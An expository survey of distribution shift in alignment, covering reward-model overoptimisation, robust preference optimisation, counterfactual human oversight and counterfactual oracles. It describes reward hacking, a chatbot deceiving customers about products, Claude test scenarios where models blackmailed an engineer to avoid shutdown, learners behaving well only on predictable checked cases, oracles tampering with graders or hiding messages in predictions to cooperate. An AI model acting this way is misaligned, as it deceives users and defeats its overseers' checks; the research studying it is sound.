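SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and in this experiment the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. SAMPLR also needs the true odds of the hidden fact. If the designer in the fruit task believed that the apple was correct 80% of the time, the expected rewards would seem to be 2.4 for the apple and 2.0 for the banana. The corrected agent would learn to eat the apple and earn 2.1 on average, instead of the 3.0 it would earn from the banana.

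## Language models trained on human ratings and used in new situations

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish between two goals. For a language model that answers open-ended questions, nobody can write down a correct reward, so developers estimate one from people's choices between answers. The estimate is most reliable for answers like the ones people compared, but training moves the model's answers away from those.

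### From comparisons to a policy

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps.

1. Developers train a pretrained model on good example answers. The result is the starting policy.
2. The starting policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
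3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher should win 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

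The reward model's input is a prompt with a complete answer. Training the policy makes some answers more common and others rarer, while the rating that people would give each answer stays the same, so the reward model undergoes covariate shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this in the same terms and gives answer length as an example.

Suppose each 100 words adds one point to an answer's quality up to 300 words, and each further 100 words subtracts one. If the starting policy writes answers of 50 to 250 words, a reward model trained only on those answers may learn that longer is always better. It would then give an 800-word answer a score of 8, when its true quality is 3 − 5 = −2.

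The shift is also worse than a random one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation can concentrate on the answers that the reward model overrates most, and a low average error on the recorded comparisons does little to prevent this. The same thing happens when a learner picks the drug dose with the best recorded results and only a few patients received that dose.

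### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without collecting new human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on 90,000 of them. Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

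They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, relative to the starting policy, followed

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d),

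where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, the policy loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance with best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees no sign of trouble.

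Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Labelled examples run out quickly over that range. Of the 180,000 answers in the 90,000 training comparisons, about 180 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompt, but only about three would rank in the top 60,000th.

Distribution shift causes only part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. An answer with a proxy score 4 points above average then has an expected gold score only 2 points above average. Stronger selection would still raise the gold score, at half the rate of the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the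 proxy's training range, although they did not test this explanation separately.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

### The effect in newer models

Later work found similar curves with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the effect persists across RLHF, DPO and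 selection among sampled answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move with a given number of comparisons. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy stays within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy, then for any t > 0

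gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons contain at most 2M answers and say nothing about any others. Even a policy that always found the best labelled answer could gain no more than about what the highest of 2M random draws would give. If every labelled answer is relevant to the prompt, the two limits together are

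gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2M))).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the limit. Increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the trend reflects more varied data as well as more data. They selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train new policies.

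Evidence from released models is less systematic. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the GPT-5 series' odd habit of using metaphors about mythical creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured these metaphors. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, almost 80 times the rate in other responses. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

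OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then and showed the habit too. The case shows that optimisation can amplify a small reward error in a widely used product, and that the result can outlast the setting that caused it. It does not show a fall in overall quality like the one in the experiments. A bias towards unwarranted confidence, for example, would be harder to notice than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

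### What the penalty prevents

The penalty in the third step of RLHF is the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, multiplied by a constant c. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact formula:

π(answer) is proportional to π₀(answer) · exp(r(answer)/c).

Suppose one kind of bad answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the starting policy, and the reward model scores it 10 points above all other answers. With c = 1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it makes up 96% of the trained policy's answers. With c = 2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and it makes up 13%. Any answer with zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability after training.

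The penalty is the same whether a high reward reflects an error or a real improvement. If the rare answer were excellent, c = 2 would suppress it just as much. A small limit on the divergence also allows common habits to become much more common. If 10% of answers contain needless flattery, making every answer flattering requires a divergence of only log 10, or 2.3. By comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of 5.9.

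In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but at a given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. Its proxy score was higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

### Fresh labels on current answers

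Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In iterated RLHF, the current policy writes new answers, people compare them, and developers retrain the reward model before training the policy further. DAgger is similar in that an expert labels the states that the learner visits. In iterated RLHF, people label complete answers in batches between rounds of training, whereas other schemes collect labels at random moments during use.

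The reinforcement learning formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total is

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

Using fresh labels in each of k rounds therefore adds β · d · log k to the gain. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds give 1 + log 4, or about 2.4, times the gain of a single round. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since it would allow unlimited improvement.

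Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure on a simulated benchmark. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. Some methods of choosing each round's starting policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the gains from retraining diminish over successive rounds.

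*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that repeated labelling is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and proposes adapting the reward model during training using information from the policy's internal states. Neither relabelling nor this adaptation corrects mistakes in the human judgements, so if people prefer an answer that only looks right, new labels will reinforce the error.

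### Training for the worst plausible users

A policy can also fail because its users differ from the people who supplied the comparisons. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, built a distributionally robust version of DPO for this problem. DPO works with the margin between the preferred answer a and the rejected answer b,

m = c · [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))],

and minimises the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which rewards the policy for making a more likely relative to b. TPO minimises the worst-case loss over an uncertainty set that allows three kinds of change.

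- The mix of user groups may change by a limited total variation distance. If two groups each supply half of the data and the radius is 0.2, the group with the higher loss can get a weight of up to 70%.
- Prompts may change. The adversary shifts the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss, and pays a penalty for large shifts. The two answers and the recorded choice stay the same.
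- Preferences may change. The adversary may reverse up to a share ρ of the choices.

The last change has a simple effect on the loss. Reversing a choice replaces m with −m, which raises the loss by exactly m, so the adversary reverses choices only where m is positive. The worst-case loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρ · max(m, 0).

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin. With ρ = 0.05, the best margin is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, because beyond that point the possible loss from reversed choices outweighs the gain.

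The main experiment used a model with half a billion parameters and comparisons built from a dataset of emotional texts. The researchers changed the mix of six groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the reward function that determined which answer was better. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method ranked correctly, on average and in the worst group. WDPO, an earlier method from Xu and colleagues, uses a single Wasserstein set for the whole data distribution.

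| Test conditions | DPO, average | WDPO, average | TPO, average | DPO, worst group | WDPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 86.9 | 84.9 | **87.0** | 77.8 | 84.1 | **85.1** |
| Changed groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | **84.6** | 76.2 | 78.9 | **81.7** |
| Changed prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | **85.5** | 77.0 | 82.2 | **82.6** |
| Changed preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | **85.4** | 78.2 | 81.5 | **82.3** |
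| All three | 82.6 | 84.2 | **85.3** | 76.4 | 78.8 | **79.9** |

WDPO's better worst-group result came with a 2-point loss in average accuracy under training conditions, while TPO lost none. Most of TPO's benefit under the combined shift came from the prompt changes, and a version with only those changes reached 79.7% in the worst group. The tests favoured TPO because each shift resembled a change that its uncertainty set allowed.

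Robust training lowered some scores on general benchmarks. With ρ = 0.01, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TPO scored 20.1 on hard mathematics, against 21.4 with DPO, though it scored 63.6 instead of 61.5 on following instructions. The proven bound on the error in the robust policy's parameters also shrinks more slowly, with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. For TPO, the relevant number is the size of the smallest group. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close the gap with ordinary DPO.

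TPO's uncertainty set keeps the pairs of answers fixed, so it does not cover the new answers an optimised policy writes. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address that problem by allowing for errors in the reward model's scores. They found that planning for the lowest plausible reward was too cautious, so they minimised the largest regret instead.

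Suppose two answers have scores of 2 and 1, and the adversary may change the scores by a total of 2.

| Policy | Lowest average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher-scored answer | 0 | 1 |
| Higher-scored answer 75% of the time | 0.25 | **0.75** |
| Each answer half the time | **0.5** | 1.5 |

Maximising the worst-case reward leads to choosing between the two answers with equal probability, which ignores the reward model's ranking. Minimising regret still favours the higher-scored answer but hedges against a mistake in the ranking. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, minimising regret reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for the standard algorithms GRPO and PPO. Maximising the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so it did more harm than the overoptimisation it was meant to prevent.

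### Safety training on unfamiliar tasks

Developers also train models to behave safely, but they cannot include every situation in which a model might do harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model with tools and a strong goal sometimes acted in clearly unethical ways, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training for these models was ordinary chat without tools, and the researchers concluded that this was largely why the failure occurred.

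Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 scenarios built like the tests, in which the assistant never took the unethical option. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

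Training transferred better with a different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model has no tools in these conversations and no goal of its own to protect. After training on 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the original tests as it did after training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it had the best overall result on the audits.

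The researchers had used Claude to rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%, hardly lower than before training, so the choice of topic does not explain this success. Kutasov and colleagues believe that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action alone. This is plausible, because a refusal to blackmail someone in one scenario is consistent with many rules, and a stated reason eliminates some of them. The rewriting may also have improved the examples in other ways.

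Other training material very different from the tests also helped. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

Evidence from released models also suggests that training on test-like scenarios transfers poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero on the tests. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them, although the two models also differ in other ways. The evidence that training on ethical advice transfers better comes from experiments on older models. Kutasov and colleagues used one family of fictional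 dilemmas to choose between datasets, so the low scores on those dilemmas are weaker evidence of transfer than the results on the separate audits.

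## Systems that act on the answer a human would have given

A reward model trained on a fixed batch of ratings becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from that batch. Asking a person about every decision would avoid this, but people are slow and their time is expensive. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes asking a person about a tiny random share of decisions. For every decision, the system acts on the answer it predicts a person would give.

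### The human in the counterfactual loop

For each decision, the scheme works as follows.

1. The system predicts what feedback a human would give on each possible action if consulted.
2. It acts on that prediction.
3. A biased coin comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
4. On heads, a person studies the case and gives real feedback, which becomes training data. On tails, nobody looks at it.

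Christiano's original description puts the coin flip before the decision, but *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* puts it afterwards, so that the system cannot see the result when it acts. As in DAgger, the labels cover situations that the learner itself reaches, but here they keep arriving for as long as people use the system.

The overseer can take hours over a decision that the machine made in a second, and could be a committee instead of one person. One overseer can also serve many machines. If one decision in 100,000 needed review, a warehouse with 1,000 machines that each make 10,000 decisions a day would produce about 100 cases a day.

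A hundred labels a day is not much to learn human judgement from, but Christiano expects a capable system to draw on other information too. For example, someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without having seen a box dropped. A weaker system would have to consult people more often or share labels with many similar systems.

With a strong predictor, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human would also have made. A weak predictor may also miss problems that a human who was present would catch. Even so, it could do better than a human who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. Christiano suggests testing this by recording the context of such decisions and checking whether the human or the machine better predicts the result of long deliberation.

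### What the average rating hides

Let x be the situation, a an action and R the rating. The system chooses the action that maximises

E[R | x, a, heads],

the average predicted rating given that the coin comes up heads. Christiano uses the same kind of objective in *Approval directed agents*, where an agent estimates the expected rating that a person named Hugh would give each action. The average covers everything the system does not know about the consultation, such as who will be on duty, what they will notice and how long they will think.

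Suppose all ten evaluators would rate action A 6, while seven would rate action B 10 and three would rate it 0. The system chooses B because its average is higher, 7 against 6, even though three of the ten consider it as bad as possible. The designer could instead rank actions by the highest rating that at least 90% of evaluators would match or exceed. That rule selects A, but it also lets any group larger than a tenth of the evaluators block an action. Random labelling does not determine which rule is right.

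The average can also be 7 with a single evaluator, if the system is 70% sure that this person would give B a 10 and 30% sure they would give it a 0. Asking that person before acting would then resolve the uncertainty. When evaluators disagree, asking one of them reveals only that person's score. A system that uses only the average treats uncertainty about one person the same way as disagreement between people.

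### Why labelled and unlabelled cases match

Suppose the coin is independent of the situation and the decision, so that P(heads | x, a) = P(heads). By Bayes' rule,

P(x, a | heads) = P(heads | x, a) · P(x, a) / P(heads) = P(x, a).

The same calculation for tails also gives P(x, a), so labelled and unlabelled cases have the same distribution and every importance weight is 1. If 2% of the unlabelled decisions are faults, the expected share among the labelled ones is also 2%. This holds no matter how strange the situations are or what the system learned from before.

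The proof depends on the system acting on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads. Suppose it instead waited for the human's answer on heads and followed that. If 5% of its own decisions were wrong and the human caught every mistake, none of the labelled decisions would be wrong, but 5% of the unlabelled ones still would be.

### What a hundred labels can show

At a labelling rate of 0.001%, ten million decisions produce about 100 labels. If the true fault rate is f, the chance that none of the 100 labelled decisions is faulty is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is 2.95%. Finding no faults in the sample therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the fault rate is below about 3%, which allows almost 300,000 faults among the ten million decisions.

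A one-in-a-million fault would occur about ten times in those decisions, and the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 1 in 10,000. Bounding the fault rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean labels. At five minutes each, those labels would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work.

Each fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being labeled, so on average 100,000 faults occur by the time one is labeled, whether faults are common or rare. This is tolerable if a fault means a dented box, but not if a fault does irreversible harm the first time it occurs.

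Labelling suspicious cases more often helps somewhat. Suppose a screening rule flags 1% of decisions, including all ten of the rare faults, and the coin's probability for flagged cases rises to 0.1%. The number of labels roughly doubles, and the chance of catching at least one of the faults rises from 0.01% to about 1%. Weighting each label from a flagged case at 1/100 of the others keeps the estimated fault rate unbiased. The gain disappears if the rule doesn't flag the faults that matter.

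The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is working on a way to estimate the probability of rare failures without sampling them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes estimators that would work from a network's weights. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimated probability. This could in principle reduce the risk of a failure that has never occurred, but the estimators do not yet exist for such systems.

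### When the guarantee fails

Asking a person to rate a decision can change its consequences. Suppose a machine leaves a fire door open, and the person asked to rate this shuts the door, sees that no harm followed and gives a good rating. If only one in every 100,000 such cases is rated, nobody shuts the door in the other 99,999. The rating is then based on unusual consequences, even though the decision itself was typical. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to rate the decision without intervening, which is hard to ask of someone who can see the danger.

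Consultations can also affect which situations the system meets later. This hardly matters at a consultation rate of 0.001%, but if developers start at 10%, many of the situations in the early data will have followed an intervention. The sample correctly represents that period, but it may not represent what happens once the developers reduce the rate.

When labels arrive late, errors go uncorrected in the meantime. If the system makes 10 million decisions a day and a review takes a week, it makes 70 million decisions before the first correction can arrive. If a new type of packaging makes 5% of those decisions wrong, that is 3.5 million errors.

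A changing world causes a similar problem even when reviews are fast, because a random sample of last month's decisions reflects conditions across that month rather than today's. If the fault rate climbed steadily from zero to 4% during the month, the rate in the labels would average 2%, half of today's rate. Christiano recommends training continuously on data in chronological order so that the learner can follow trends. The learner still cannot learn about an unforeseen change until some labels reflect it.

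The guarantee fails completely if the learner can tell which cases will get a label. For example, if reviewers label only decisions made during office hours, the learner may come to behave differently at night, and no label would correct it. If a learner could predict the random number generator behind the coin, it could behave well only on the labeled cases and still have a perfect record. Christiano doubts that researchers will ever need cryptographically secure random numbers to prevent this, but notes that a nearly perfect solution requires fairly few resources.

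Unpredictable labels also do not force the system to keep consulting people. Christiano notes that a flexible system that wanted to cut humans out would have many opportunities to do so under any form of oversight. The scheme therefore has to rely on the system having no motive to cut them out.

### Checking a system trained on other data

Random labels can be valuable even if the system learns mainly from other data, because a developer needs test data from actual use to know how accurate the system is. Training data may come from old records, simulators or another company's warehouse. If the test data come from the same sources, a good score is weak evidence that the system will be accurate in the new warehouse.

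Suppose a system agrees with human judgement on 99.9% of a million recorded decisions from its old warehouse, but 12 of 100 randomly selected decisions in its new warehouse are faults. The fault rate in the new warehouse is probably between 6% and 20%, and the million old records do not lower that estimate. Conversely, if a system trained on very unusual data makes no faults in 10,000 random checks, its fault rate during the period of the checks is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The CoinRun agents would have passed any test on levels with the coin at the end, but a few random checks on the levels with moved coins would have revealed their faults.

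A developer can use the same label for both testing and training by scoring the system's decision against it before adding the label to the training data. The resulting score is an average over the versions of the system that made the decisions.

Such a test covers only conditions that have already occurred. A system that behaves well until a particular date or event would pass every random check before then. Later checks could reveal the change, but at a rate of 0.001% they would take a long time.

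### Oracles whose answers stay hidden

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world because people act on its answers. Training an oracle for accuracy can reward it for making self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because people hear them.

Suppose an oracle has to give the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it announces more than 50%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. Otherwise the bank fails with probability 5%. Both 5% and 99% are correct once announced, but the expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first answer and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. An oracle trained to minimise this error therefore does better by announcing 99%, which will probably cause the bank to fail.

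Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, removed this reward with what they call a counterfactual oracle. In a small random share of episodes, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other episodes, people read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. If F is the quantity in question, o the answer and E the erasure, the expected reward in an erased episode is

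−E[(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)².

Nobody reads the answer in the rewarded episodes, so F does not depend on o there, and the best answer is o = E[F | E]. In the bank example this is 5%. An oracle that announced 99% would receive no reward when depositors heard it and would make a large error when they didn't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point using a causal diagram with two copies of the world. The oracle's reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

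Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies' baseline profits, earned when the prediction was hidden, ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a baseline of 6, a hidden prediction of 6 is accurate, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-fulfilling prediction would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

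The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those but not in public episodes. By the formula, a perfect answer about the hidden case misses the public result by 30% of the baseline. *Contest*, Armstrong's call for good questions to ask such an oracle, says the problem is that the answer describes a world its readers do not live in.

That is sometimes what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking which risks lie ahead, where a good answer leads people to prevent what it predicts. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model.

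Other questions require expensive preparation. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment in the erased episodes, when nobody has seen the oracle's answer. Operators must also resist asking again when an answer stays hidden. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect them to rephrase the question and ask it again. If the second answer becomes public, it can influence the outcome used to score the first.

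### Four conditions and the remaining problems

An erased episode is a case that the coin flip has selected for training. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* uses this to connect the two proposals, describes Christiano's scheme as a counterfactual oracle that predicts human feedback, and lists four essential conditions.

- Supervised training: only an automated system sees the output during a training episode, and it computes a simple distance between the output and the correct label.
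- Independent labelling: the output has no influence on the label.
- Online learning: training never stops, so the oracle can adjust to change.
- Random selection: any case may become a training case, and the learner cannot predict which.

Independent labelling also matters for human feedback. An evaluator who saw the predicted rating before giving their own might be swayed by it, much as a published forecast affects a company's profit. The evaluator should therefore see the situation and the action but not the prediction.

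Dai sees several safety problems that these conditions do not solve. The oracle might perform very badly while it adjusts to a change. An imperfect prediction of a person might resemble a human-like agent with different values. The oracle might also predict that a hostile AI system or government will take control of its training labels, and give answers that suit the future controller. Similarly, it might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change the labels at some point. Finally, training may produce a network that pursues something other than a low error on the current question.

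In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the grading system is a physical device, so a sufficiently capable oracle might try to tamper with it. Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the output just stays in memory until a simple program compares it with an independent label. Another commenter pointed out that gradient descent would not train the oracle to tamper.

Dai then conceded a harder problem. The training results cannot distinguish a network that tries to be accurate from one that tries to make the recorded error small, because the two behave identically until tampering becomes possible. Even the accurate network might try to change the label to match its answer. Random selection does not help, because both networks would have a perfect record on every checked case.

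The commenters also discussed whether an oracle might give a worse answer now to make later questions easier. A training method that keeps whichever networks succeed over many episodes, as in the population experiment by Krueger and colleagues, would favour this behaviour. Ordinary gradient descent has no obvious mechanism for favouring it, since each update reduces the error on the current episode. One participant still found it plausible that training would produce such a network by accident, if networks that optimise for later episodes are simpler or easier to find.

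### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer does not help much if people can read another's. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, with separate coins, and ask about the company with a baseline profit of 6. Investors react to whichever answer they can see. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, they usually still see the second's. If the second predicts 6, the profit is 7.8, so the first learns to predict 7.8. The second oracle then learns from a profit of

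0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88.

The predictions keep rising until both reach 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction, even though each oracle has learned only from episodes in which its own answer was hidden. Rubi and Johannes describe the same dynamic for two AI companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already warned against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

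If the oracles used the same coin, their answers would be hidden in the same episodes and both would learn to predict 6, but competing firms would have to coordinate. Rubi and Johannes consider a different counterfactual, in which nobody can build an oracle. That would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no real episode takes place in such a world. They also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if a much simpler system with fixed answers replaced it.

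A more speculative objection is that oracles could cooperate without communicating. Armstrong, in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, accepts that two counterfactual oracles could each hide in their answers the design for an AI system that would reward the other. Hiding a message in the last few digits of a prediction would barely reduce its accuracy. A shared coin might not prevent this, since an oracle only has to suspect that others like it exist.

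One commenter proposed that each oracle assume every computation like its own outputs nothing. Specifying which computations count as alike is hard, and another participant questioned whether the people posing the question could do so without a model of the other oracle. Armstrong adds that whether oracles would cooperate in this way depends on how they make decisions, what rewards they get and what precautions people take.

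### Answers that people do read

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question itself, which assumes that nobody reads the answer. Anyone who reads it knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one they are in.

An oracle could instead give an answer that remains correct after publication, but there may be several such answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the reply. Any of 10%, 80% or 90% would turn out to be correct if announced. An oracle that picks one therefore affects her company's chances, and a capable system could learn to choose answers that serve its own goals.

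Heitzig therefore has the oracle report a set of probabilities, defined in advance as the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt any part of it. The calculation starts with the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer, then repeatedly adds the probabilities that would result from announcing what the set already contains, until nothing new appears.

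Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, and announcing a probability p makes the chance 0.28 + 0.6p. Announcing 40% makes it 52%, announcing 52% makes it about 59%, and repeating this approaches 70%, at which point the announced probability equals the resulting chance. If people given a range act on some value within it, the oracle reports the range from 40% to 70%. A counterfactual oracle would report 40%, and an oracle that looked for a self-fulfilling answer would report 70%.

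The oracle still influences the founder and her investors, but it no longer chooses among the possible answers. However, its answer is less precise, and it needs a good estimate of how people would react to each possible report. The smallest set can also miss self-fulfilling answers that the calculation never reaches, so Heitzig offers a larger set that includes all of them.

The objection has less force against the human in the counterfactual loop, because the system uses the predicted rating to choose an action and does not have to show the rating to anyone. Whether the human would have approved of an action is a meaningful question even if nobody asks it, as long as asking would not have changed the consequences.

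### Ratings after simulated consequences

Random selection ensures that people rate typical decisions, but it does not make their ratings correct. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *RLHS* with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see simulated consequences before they rate the advice.

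Their main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot knows the features of three products that the customer cannot see. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. A large language model played both the customer and the evaluator.

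When customers rated it right after the conversation, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters learned to please them by misleading them. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average rating reached 0.97 while true utility fell to −0.71, so at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable.

With hindsight simulation, the simulated customer first decides whether to buy. The large language model, used as a world model, then simulates what the customer finds out, and the evaluator rates the chatbot only after that. The average rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

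Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 8 billion parameters on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirements.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
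| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | **3.71** | **0.43** | **23%** |

The ratings before the outcome were almost the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The study used ten scenarios with replies written in advance, and ten people saw each chatbot in each scenario. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how people react to these replies than of how the chatbots would behave across many products. Still, the second chatbot consistently did better across the scenarios.

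Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. On a set of tests of whether a model makes up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.50 after training with hindsight simulation, and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

The method relies on the simulator rather than on the evaluator's foresight. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to deceive, as long as it does not see the conversation, because its errors then do not depend on what the chatbot said. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which is less accurate, true utility was still 0.12.

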